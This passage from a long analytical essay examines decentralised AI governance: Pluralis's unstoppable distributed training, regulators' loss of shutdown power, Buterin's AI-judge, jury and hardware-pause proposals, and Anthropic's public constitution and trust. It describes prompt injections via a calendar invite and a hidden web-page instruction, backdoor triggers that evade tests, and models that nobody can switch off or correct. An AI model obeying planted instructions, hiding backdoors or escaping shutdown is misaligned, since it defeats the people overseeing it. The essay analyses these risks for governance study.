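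The run provides some evidence that this kind of training is hard to disrupt. About two thirds of the way through, many contributors left at once. The model's error rose, then fell back within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. Pluralis' *Overview* of the system describes such resilience as a goal, so that training would slow down but continue if a government suddenly cancelled cloud contracts.

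### The no-off problem

A model spread over a network keeps running for as long as enough peers stay online, whereas a few people can cut the power to a data centre. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". He worries about a model persuasive enough to keep recruiting computers, which it could do without being conscious or having goals of its own. All its operators would have to withdraw within a short time to stop it.

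The model's owners would lose money by leaving. The more capable the model, the more they earn, and newcomers would have to turn down the same income. Those who stayed might earn more as others left, since customers would have fewer peers to choose from.

Long expects such networks to train models larger than any company's. He notes that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what the 350,000 chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. Companies have built much bigger clusters since, and Pluralis remains far below this scale. But if he is right about how much computing power people will contribute for pay, the model that nobody can switch off could also be the most capable in existence.

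Long considers two emergency measures. The first is for outsiders to join a dangerous training run and ruin it with bad contributions. This works only if the network checks contributions poorly, so better checks would also prevent this kind of intervention. Pluralis says that it has not yet built defences against hostile peers, so for now sabotage remains possible, but vandals could use it too. Sabotage would not work against a finished model, because peers no longer change the weights. The second measure is to physically disrupt communications, which could cut off many people who have nothing to do with the model.

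Correcting a dangerous model would be almost as hard as stopping it. Suppose engineers train a safer version of the ten-piece model and ask everyone to switch to it. If each peer has a 20% chance of keeping the old version, perhaps because it attracts more customers, the old version has an 89% chance of surviving.

### Long's answer

Long nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. One of his reasons is that the training data and methods, which companies keep secret, would be public. He thinks this transparency would eliminate the danger of models with hidden harmful behaviour.

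That goes too far, because knowing the training data isn't enough to predict everything a model will do, and a peer could mix in examples of its own, as Jana did. Long and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling also prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful AI service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements. Outsiders could then notice some kinds of misbehaviour, but they would still depend on the peers to act.

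His argument about shared governance is better. Anyone with the weights of an open model can remove its safeguards. Under Protocol Learning, many peers would have to agree to retrain the model, so one criminal couldn't do this alone. If extracting the weights really is impractical, this is a considerable advantage over releasing them. But repairs would also be delayed by the need for broad agreement, and the peers who had to approve them would be earning money from the existing model.

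Long also expects companies to race less, because cooperating would produce better models than competing. This assumes that the network overtakes the companies, and until it does, it would be one more competitor. It also assumes that no rival network appears.

These arguments make a reasonable case that Protocol Learning would protect people from a company that abuses its control, and from some kinds of misuse. It would offer little protection if the model itself is dangerous and its owners are slow to recognise this or unwilling to act.

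Pluralis can switch off the current system because it controls the credentials and some essential pieces. Keeping that power would give the company much the same control that Protocol Learning was supposed to take away from companies. If it gives the power up, it will have to decide whether anyone else should hold it. Several independent parties could hold it jointly, as in the shared pause button that Vitalik Buterin has proposed. That would fit the idea of shared control, but Pluralis would have to build it in before it gave up its own control, since the owners might have little reason to agree to it later.

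### What regulators would lose

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two developments that people often confuse: distributed training, in which one company uses several data centres, and decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers without central coordination. A fully decentralised network might have nobody to receive an order like the one of June 2026.

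Kryś and colleagues expect regulators to find it harder to notice such training, hold anyone responsible and shut a model down. They regard this last difficulty, the no-off problem, as unsolved. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing also become harder to enforce when no single operator can report the total. Open-weight models are less of a problem for shutdown, because running one for many people still takes specialised chips, usually in data centres that a government can find. A network that also ran its models on scattered computers could remove that point of control.

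They think regulation would still be of some use. Training a powerful model would continue to take an enormous number of chips, so export controls on chips would still matter, and large companies would probably stay ahead. They also see benefits in decentralisation, including protection against concentrated power and ways to learn from private data without collecting it in one place. They take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall.

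Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is more worried. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, and he wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development. He lists advances in distributed training among the ways they could lose it. His proposed agreement between states would restrict research on such training, presumably including much of Pluralis's work. If the methods improved anyway, governments might have to monitor much smaller groups of chips. This more intrusive monitoring would be unwelcome to people who support decentralisation because they distrust central authority.

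Barnett also explains why it is better to prevent a dangerous model than to delete it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a government could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy was left. If an unextractable model worked as planned, there would be no complete copies to hunt for. The 20 holders of one piece could end the model by deleting their copies of that piece, although nobody could be sure that all 20 had done so.

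Long fairly objects that leaving the off switch with governments lets the countries where companies develop the leading models set the rules for everyone else, when most users never chose those governments. The June order, which barred foreign nationals from Fable, is a good example. But this is an argument for giving more countries a say in when to stop a model, and they would have no such say over a model that nobody can stop.

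### Marking copies instead of preventing them

Sentient, another decentralised AI project, has proposed a different way for a model's owners to get paid. The owners would publish the weights, but first train the model to give particular, very unlikely answers to a set of secret questions. These pairs of questions and answers are called fingerprints. An owner who suspects that a company is running the model without a licence can ask the company's chatbot some of the secret questions.

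Suppose an unrelated model would give the right answer to each question once in a thousand tries. Three right answers in a row would then happen by chance only once in a billion tries, so they would be good evidence that the chatbot runs the marked model. The owner could then demand payment or go to court. The owner needs a large supply of questions, because each is safe to use only a few times before the company could learn to recognise it and block the answer. The company might also weaken the fingerprints by training the model further.

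This could work reasonably well against an established business that sells a chatbot to the public and has assets to lose. It would be little use against someone who runs the model privately, since the owner can't query it, or against an anonymous seller whom no court can find. Fingerprints also only identify which model someone is running. They don't stop that person from removing its safeguards or allow the owner to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Outside researchers could at least examine the published weights for hidden behaviour, which they couldn't do with a model that Pluralis had made unextractable.

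## Vitalik Buterin's proposals: markets, human juries and a shared pause button

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain that hosts many DAOs, and has promoted decentralisation for more than a decade, but he is cautious about combining blockchains with AI. In *Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications*, Buterin (2024) recalls that people had asked him for years where the two technologies could usefully meet, and that he had thought only a few applications were worth exploring.

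Buterin considers it especially risky for a blockchain or DAO to let an AI make decisions under its rules. He would rather have many AIs compete to give answers while people judge a sample of the answers. For emergencies, he has described a way for international bodies to pause most of the world's large-scale AI computing. Pluralis's planned models would lack this kind of off switch.

### Defence as well as decentralisation

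Buterin set out his general position in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He takes seriously the idea that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, because almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and protect itself from humans. He also fears that AI will let very few people rule everyone else. OpenAI was serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he thinks similar technology could let a political elite of 500, "or even a 5-person board", control a whole country.

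Decentralised AI mainly addresses the fear of a small elite, while Buterin's own programme, d/acc, is meant to address both fears. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The aim is to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, without handing more power to a central authority.

In *d/acc* (2025), he illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. People carry air testers that can detect a new virus from a single breath. When a tester warns them, about 60% put on a mask or stay at home, and the outbreak ends within two months without anyone being forced to comply. An air tester helps people avoid a disease but is of little use to someone who wants to spread one.

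Buterin thinks many enthusiasts for decentralised AI pay too little attention to defence. If attacking is easier than defending, spreading powerful AI widely could cause a catastrophe or lead people to accept a protector who then stays in power permanently. He adds that decentralisation alone does not adequately address the risk that AIs will take power from humans. MEXC reported that by February 2026 he was comparing the race towards AGI to the unchecked speed and scale that Ethereum was created to challenge.

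### Why an AI makes a poor judge

Suppose the ten translators get tired of voting on expenses and let an AI model decide which claims their common fund should pay. The model runs on Carl's server, and the blockchain pays every claim the model approves.

If the model's weights are public, Ben can download them and run his own copy. He wants the club to buy him a sofa, so he tests thousands of descriptions of it on that copy. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the model, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 5,000 will work. Ben then submits a description that worked and gets the sofa.

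Carl could keep the weights secret to prevent this. But then the other members couldn't check whether the model favours Carl's claims, so they would have to trust him as they would any treasurer. Buterin concludes that a secret AI judge is no better than an ordinary centralised service.

Secrecy doesn't fully protect the model either. Ben could train a substitute to do the same job and look for descriptions that fool the substitute. Inputs that fool one model often fool another, even if the two have different designs and training data. Buterin therefore wants to limit who can query a hidden model and how often. If Ben had only three attempts at the odds above, his chance of success would be 0.3%.

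Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to check that they are human, uses a strict version of this defence. Its model accepts only images signed by the project's own camera. Buterin warns that this may still fail, since people can fool biometric systems by wearing patches or jewellery on their faces.

He also suggests hiding the training data, because attackers can use it to build a substitute model. A DAO could decide who may contribute data and who may query the model, with encryption keeping the rest private. But hiding the data makes it easier for a contributor to slip in poisoned examples. The people who jointly protect the secrets might also collude, which Buterin says has happened repeatedly in systems that move money between blockchains.

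A demonstration in September 2025 supported his doubts. Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch, found that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into giving away private data. Richardson (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*, quotes Buterin's response. If an AI allocates funding, he wrote, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. (A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules.)

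### What a cryptographic proof adds

Cryptography can solve part of Carl's problem. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Carl could publish a hash of the secret model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. He could then attach a proof to every decision, showing that the model with that hash produced it from the claim the member submitted.

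The other members could check the proof with much less computing than it takes to run the model. Allen and colleagues explain that, under standard assumptions, the chance of forging such a proof is negligible. Carl could no longer swap in a different model or quietly reverse a decision. Such proofs could benefit SingularityNET's customers in the same way and would ease Mafrur's verification dilemma.

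Producing the proof is expensive, though. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and Buterin wrote in 2024 that proving this part multiplied its cost by less than four. For the remaining steps, the best practical methods multiplied the cost by about 200. If those steps were 5% of the work, proving everything would cost up to about 14 times as much as running the model:

(0.95 × 4) + (0.05 × 200) = 13.8

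He expected further research to bring this down considerably.

A proof can also cover test results. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for proving how a private model scored on a benchmark, including a safety test. Carl could show that the hidden model rejected 498 of 500 fraudulent claims, and that the same model handled Ben's claim. The members would learn a lot more from this than from the model's identity alone.

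It still wouldn't show that the model is good, because a test can miss a hidden trigger like Jana's rare phrase. If someone had trained the model to approve any claim for an "azure teapot", the proofs could correctly show that it got an excellent score and that it approved Ben's teapot claim. Carl could also choose easy test claims, and the proof of the score would still be valid.

The input may be false too. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can confirm which website the report came from, but not whether it is raining in New York.

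Buterin is more confident about a modest use of these proofs. A social media company could publish the hash of the model that ranks its posts, prove that it uses that model, and release the weights a year later. Users could then test the model for bias, while anyone who wanted to manipulate the rankings would get only an outdated version. That seems sensible for ranking posts, but finding a problem a year later could be far too late for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

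### Many AIs and a small jury

Buterin prefers to let AIs take part in a system whose rules people can understand. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*, he called such uses "the most immediately promising and the easiest to get right". He thought a single decentralised AI that other applications trust would be the hardest to get right. Such an AI is much closer to what the ASI Alliance wants to build.

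One possibility is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell claims that pay out depending on the answer to a question. Suppose a claim pays $1 if a forum post turns out to break the rules, and its price is 40 cents. An AI that puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 30 cents by buying. If someone has fooled it, it loses its own money, and a better AI can profit by correcting the price. Few people would trade in a market with a subsidy of only $50, but Buterin expects thousands of AIs would. People would have to settle only the few disputes where both sides had staked a lot.

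Deep funding, Buterin's scheme for sharing money among open-source projects, uses a human jury more directly. He describes it as "Open market of AIs as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", and used a version of the phrase as the title of another essay in 2025.

Suppose a charity wants to divide $100,000 among the projects that helped make a free translation program. It asks jurors to compare two projects at a time and say how much more one contributed than the other, because they would give poor answers if asked what each project is worth to humanity. In a study that Buterin cites, people offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000 birds or 200,000.

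There are 1,000 such comparisons. Anyone can enter an AI model that answers all of them. Jurors answer a random 50, and the models' builders don't know which. The charity then looks for the mix of models that comes closest to the jury's answers. The table shows how this would work with three models and only three of the jury's comparisons. Each figure is the percentage of the credit that goes to the first project in the pair.

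| | Jury | Nadia's model | Omar's model | Petra's model | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary or spell checker | 80 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Grammar guide or word list | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Phrase book or place names | 60 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

The spell checker's web page contains a hidden instruction to give it all the credit, and Petra's model followed it. If the charity measures closeness by adding up the squared errors, the best mix is 75% Nadia's model and 25% Omar's. For the dictionary, that gives (0.75 × 90) + (0.25 × 50) = 80. Petra's model gets no weight, although it was the only one to match the jury exactly on the phrase book. If a $10,000 prize were split according to these weights, Nadia would receive $7,500 and Omar $2,500.

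The mix then fills in all the comparisons, including those no juror saw, and the charity traces the credit from project to project. If the dictionary earned 30% of the program's credit, and a word list earned 20% of the dictionary's, the word list would receive 6% through the dictionary, or $6,000.

Buterin likes this arrangement because jurors can spend a long time on a few questions, and because no single company's AI decides everything. Having few answers also leaves fewer opportunities for corruption. But the 50 answers influence where $100,000 goes, an average of $2,000 each, so a bribed juror could still do a lot of damage.

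Competition between models doesn't correct mistakes they all make. All three gave the grammar guide 30%, so no mix of them could reach the jury's 40%. A small sample can also miss a rare problem. If the spell checker appeared in only ten of the 1,000 comparisons, the jury's 50 would have a 60% chance of including none of those ten. The jury would have to answer 250 to cut that chance to about 6%.

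### When the jury cannot judge

The scheme rewards agreement with the jury, which is useful only if the jury is usually right. Suppose jurors must decide which of two repairs does more to make an AI model safe. The first repair hides a backdoor from the usual tests and comes with a persuasive explanation. The second removes the backdoor, but its explanation is hard to follow. An expert would give the first repair 10% of the credit, but the jurors give it 80%.

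A model that agreed with the expert would be 70 points away from the jury, while one that had learned what impresses jurors could match them exactly and win the prize. The winning model would then apply the same bad judgement to hundreds of comparisons that no human reads. Ivo had a similar problem on Bittensor, where a validator who found a backdoor earned less for reporting it. Human feedback during training can fail the same way, so a jury doesn't avoid this part of the alignment problem.

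Smaller questions might help, since jurors who can't compare two repairs might be able to check whether one of them still lets a particular attack through. The charity could also appoint experts, but that would give a few people more power. Buterin noticed this drawback in a funding programme run by Optimism, another blockchain project, where relying on a fairly small group of expert judges made popularity matter less and personal connections matter more.

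Sometimes the jury could wait to see what happens. If a repaired program crashes a month later, jurors don't need to understand the code to see that the repair failed. But a backdoor may do nothing until someone uses it, and by then it may be too late to pay the people who gave the right warning.

By 2026 Buterin's proposals relied more on AI to make up for people's limited attention. He argued that language models "massively scale human judgement", according to HODL FM. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* describes his proposal for personal AI "stewards", which would learn from someone's past actions and vote in DAOs for them. BeTrueCore agrees with him that low turnout and concentrated power are problems, but would rather have people vote for themselves, with cryptography protecting their votes.

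Stewards might well raise turnout. They could also have the same problem as the AI judge: if many people used the same model, one jailbreak could change all their votes. Under token-weighted voting, a rich holder's steward would have more votes than a poor holder's.

Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes Buterin calling "AI becomes the government" dystopian and "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong". The same month, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he criticised a developer's plans for an autonomous agent because they would lengthen "the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. A steward that votes without its owner reading the proposal seems to lengthen that distance too. A steward would fit his views better if it summarised proposals, voted on routine matters and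 left important decisions to its owner.

### A weekly permit for AI chips

Better defences and voting systems will take years to build. The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most convincing came from people in AI safety, who thought AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that with so little time, speeding up good technologies isn't enough and governments must also slow down dangerous ones.

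His first suggestion in *d/acc* is to make people legally liable for the harm that AI does. He would start with users, then add the companies that run or develop models, since an individual user may not be able to pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, which would encourage everyone to improve their security. He thinks the law could reasonably put a "tax" on control, so that developers who keep control of what they build have to use some of that control for public purposes. However, a company might escape the tax by building a model that nobody controls.

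If liability weren't enough, Buterin would support a pause intended to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. He suggests putting a secure component in new industrial-scale AI hardware so that the hardware runs only if it receives three signatures each week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, which he doesn't name, and at least one of these would have no military affiliation.

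All three signatures would be necessary, so any one body could cause a pause by refusing to sign. The same signatures would work on every device, so the bodies couldn't authorise one company's hardware and switch off another's. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would prevent the bodies from secretly giving them to a favoured user.

Requiring all three signatures rather than any two matters a lot. The table compares the two rules, assuming that the bodies act independently.

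| | Three signatures needed | Two signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause in a real emergency, if each body has a 50% chance of refusing to sign | 87.5% | 50% |
| Chance of an accidental pause during a year, if each body fails to sign one week in 1,000 | 14% | 0.02% |

Buterin's rule makes it much easier to stop a dangerous AI, but also to stop the world's AI computing by mistake. It protects well against thieves who want to keep the hardware running during a pause, since they would need all three signing keys. But someone who wanted to cause a pause would need to disable or intimidate only one of the three signing bodies.

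The pause could also be delayed, because if a body discovered a danger the day after signing, the hardware could keep running for almost another week.

### Chipmakers, armies and laptops

The plan depends on very few companies making advanced AI chips, a kind of concentration that supporters of decentralisation usually dislike. Inspectors could watch a few factories, and a rule for a few manufacturers would cover almost all new hardware. If hundreds of companies could make the chips, some would probably sell them without the secure component.

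Hardware already in use wouldn't have the component either. A 90% cut in computing power would be possible only if at least 90% of that power came from hardware with the component. If the world's computing power tripled every year and all the new hardware had the component, older machines would still supply 11% after two years. Governments would therefore have to start well before the emergency.

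Buterin thinks armies are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and he expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety laws. He argues that a limit built into all hardware would be harder to waive than a law, and that random inspections could check that it was in place. But a government with a chip factory on its territory could still order unrestricted chips for its army and keep inspectors out. The plan would work best if the major powers had already agreed to it.

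Buterin prefers such an agreement to export controls, which restrict only the other side. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that the United States should gain a decisive advantage in AI and then essentially force China to limit its computing. Buterin thinks this risks combining the dangers of a race with those of centralisation. Unlike the June 2026 order, a pause under Buterin's plan would apply to everyone equally.

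The signatories would still hold enormous power. They could stop hospitals' AI systems along with dangerous ones, and a government that influenced one of them could threaten a pause to win an unrelated dispute. Buterin replies that the ability to pause would do little harm to developers until someone used it. The all-or-nothing design would also discourage some abuses, because a government couldn't shut down its rivals without shutting down its own companies. But it might also make honest signatories hesitate to act on an uncertain warning.

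Buterin also considers hardware a more durable target for regulation than money. California's SB-1047 bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and he points out that DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. He argues that AI's quality has always depended heavily on computing power, so cutting the available computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could determine whether humans can stop a runaway AI. But if developers can find savings as large as DeepSeek's, even a tenfold cut might not slow them for long.

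Consumer hardware is exempt because Buterin wants to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops. He also expects the nuisance of connecting every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to them. The exemption protects ordinary users but leaves a gap for decentralised AI. A pause could have stopped the training of Covenant-72B, which needed data-centre chips, but it would not have reached most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B, because they had consumer graphics cards.

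The gap would grow as consumer hardware improved. Buterin admits that liability and the pause are only "temporary stopgaps", because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He would use the extra time to strengthen defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation, the three routes by which he thinks an AI might take over. He believes a year of work in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

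## Anthropic: a publicly drafted constitution and an independent trust

Buterin's pause would give outside bodies power over every large AI developer. Anthropic has tried giving outsiders a role in a single company, without a blockchain. In 2023 it trained an experimental chatbot on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The same year it announced a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can now choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. The public vote gave participants a say in how a model should behave but no power over Anthropic. The trustees have real power over the company because they can choose most of its board, but they influence its models only indirectly.

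### Rules from a thousand Americans

An AI constitution is a set of written principles that developers use to train a model. Constitutional AI, the training method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, has two stages. In the first, the model answers a difficult request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers, and an AI picks the answer in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle. Engineers use these choices to train a scoring model, then train the original model to write answers that score highly.

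The early principles came from Anthropic's staff, who drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an attempt to get principles from the public instead. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth ran the experiment with Anthropic. They had founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give people more say over new technology.

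The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. The participants added another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 each.

The many votes were spread thinly across the statements. If they had been divided equally, each statement would have had about 34, and one with 70% support would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The organisers removed hateful, off-topic and duplicate statements, so the rest got more votes than this, but the ranking of many of them must still have been fairly uncertain.

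Polis also sorts people into groups who vote alike, and it found two. The organisers favoured statements that did well in both, using a measure called group-aware consensus:

consensus = (a₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 2) × (a₂ + 1)/(n₂ + 2)

Here n is the number of votes a statement received from a group, and a is how many of them were in favour. Suppose that one group has 700 voters and the other 300, and that everyone votes on two proposed rules:

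| | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Support overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 95% | 30% | 75.5% | 0.29 |
| Rule B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

A simple majority vote would put rule A slightly ahead, but the multiplication puts rule B far ahead because rule A has little support in the smaller group. In the real experiment, this method kept out some of the most political proposals. One participant wanted the AI to put the common good above individual rights, another wanted the reverse, and neither rule was accepted.

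Huang and Siddarth then worked with Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic to turn the successful statements into principles. They grouped similar statements and rewrote them by hand in the form that the training needs. For example, a statement that the AI should be accessible to disabled people became an instruction to choose the more accessible and adaptable of two answers.

The publicly drafted constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. It also covered more of what a chatbot should do, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on what to avoid.

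### What changed in the chatbot

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution to find out whether the difference mattered. The two models did equally well on MMLU and on a test of school mathematics, and people who talked to them rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The models' answers also reflected similar political views.

The model with the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions the team measured, including age, race, religion and disability. The test uses short puzzles. One might describe a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old phoning a help desk and ask which of them can't use a computer. The passage doesn't include the answer, so a model that picks the older caller is relying on a stereotype. Better results on these puzzles are a good sign, although people rarely talk to a chatbot that way.

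*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, interprets these results as pointing towards a more democratic kind of alignment, since the public's model was as good as the company's or better. It also warns that the process is a form of majority rule. Group-aware consensus weakens this objection only where a minority is large and distinctive enough to form its own group on Polis. If 30 deaf people were spread evenly across the two groups in the example and all opposed a rule that everyone else liked, the rule would still score 0.94.

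Lower bias shows that the public constitution had some effect as a whole, but not that the model followed any particular principle in it. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows specific principles. In its own experiments, which used other models, the models followed principles about what to avoid fairly well but struggled with principles about what to do. The public constitution had more of the second kind, so the rules that people most wanted to add may have been the ones this training teaches least well.

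Alignment training also often changes behaviour only in situations like the ones used in training, so a model might follow a principle in tests and break it elsewhere.

### Who wrote the constitution of January 2026

Anthropic used the public constitution for an experimental model and kept its own constitution for Claude, its commercial model. When it released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it added a principle from the experiment about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution.

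In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its old list of principles with a much longer document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, wrote most of it, with contributions from her colleagues Joe Carlsmith, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky. They asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments, but held no public vote and recruited no representative sample. Ordinary people therefore had less say in this constitution than in the publicly drafted one, which Claude does not use.

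The new constitution addresses concentration of power by asking Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If this worked reliably, it would restore some of the leverage that people lose when AI replaces soldiers and officials. But Anthropic also trains Claude and can rewrite the constitution.

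### Advice without a vote

Anthropic controlled nearly everything in the 2023 experiment except the votes. It and its partner framed the task as choosing rules for a chatbot, so nobody voted on whether to build more powerful models or how much testing to require before release. Anthropic then decided how much of the result to use. The sample also left out everyone outside the United States, so the organisers had not consulted the foreign nationals whom the government cut off in June 2026.

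OpenAI has consulted the public on similar terms. In 2023 its non-profit arm gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and one of them built Inclusive.AI, the experiment with DAO-style voting. In 2025 the company asked over 1,000 people around the world about the rules it sets for its models. They mostly agreed with the rules, and where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes but decided itself which ones to make.

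A sceptic could fairly object to calling such exercises democratic, since they resemble market research: the company takes the suggestions it likes and can then describe its model as shaped by the public. That isn't a good reason to stop holding them, because the people who write constitutions at AI companies are few, highly educated and mostly live near one another. When 1,002 members of the public wrote a constitution, about half of it differed from the company's, and at least one of their additions ended up in a product used by millions of people.

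Consultation also has some advantages over the Alliance's token votes. Each participant counts equally, with no tokens to buy or profit from. Because the result is only advice, engineers can leave out a rule that turns out to be dangerous or impossible to train.

They can leave out an inconvenient rule just as easily. A company could partly address this by promising in advance to publish every proposal the public supported, with its reasons for rejecting any of them. It would keep the final decision, but outsiders could see when it had overruled the public. Huang and colleagues did part of this by publishing the public's constitution, which anyone can compare with Anthropic's.

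### What the trustees can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers are binding on Anthropic. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who choose the chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this inadequate because AI could do great harm or good to people who do no business with its developer and have no way to bargain with it.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form allows directors to weigh shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people whom the company affects. But this does little to protect those other interests when only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. The trust was meant to make some directors accountable to someone other than shareholders.

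It has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five in 2023, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four in office in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one left from 2023
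- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

The trust's fifth seat was empty. The trustees are distinguished, but none of them made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

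The trustees are independent of Anthropic, though not completely. Anthropic says new trustees join after consultation with the company. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint someone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee.

### Five kinds of share

The arrangement became more complicated when the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 on 18 November, for 980 million shares worth about $81 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the American securities regulator in October, divides the company's shares into five classes:

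| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The trust | A majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

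General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders are roughly in the position of Ana, who held 550 of the translators' 1,000 tokens, except that nobody can reduce their share of the vote by issuing more shares. If four of the seven founders agree, they decide the vote. The public can decide it only if no majority of the founders agrees, because the founders' votes are then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

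Seven founders and at most five trustees choose the whole board. That is at most 12 people, while nonplus estimates the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Anthropic is one company among several and the two groups can check each other. But the structure still spreads control among extremely few people. It keeps power away from investors without giving it to the public. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company and have no vote on its directors.

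The right to appoint most of the board also doesn't guarantee the trust a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examines the charter that applied before the sale. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the board had split along those lines, the trust would have lost because it had been slow to fill the vacancy.

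### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment from the beginning and wanted a way to change it if it went wrong. Most changes need the trustees' agreement, but under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power.

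It is sensible to have a way to remove the five unelected trustees if they lose their judgement, but the same provision would let investors remove them while they were doing their job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, centred its case on this risk because outsiders couldn't tell how hard the failsafe would be to use. It also pointed out that the company and some groups of large stockholders could enforce the trust's terms, but humanity, the intended beneficiary, could not.

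loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the override mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still private in October 2026. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, also complained about undisclosed terms four days before the filing.

From a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the power to override the trustees has moved from investors towards insiders. This makes it less likely that someone will abolish the trust just to raise profits, although the founders and many employees own a great deal of stock. But it offers little protection in the case that matters most for concentrated power, where the people who run the company want to do something the trustees think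 is wrong. The trustees would then need employees to side with them.

Under the filing, the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to eventually run Anthropic. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. Even if the trust's share went to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would have to follow the public benefit provisions.

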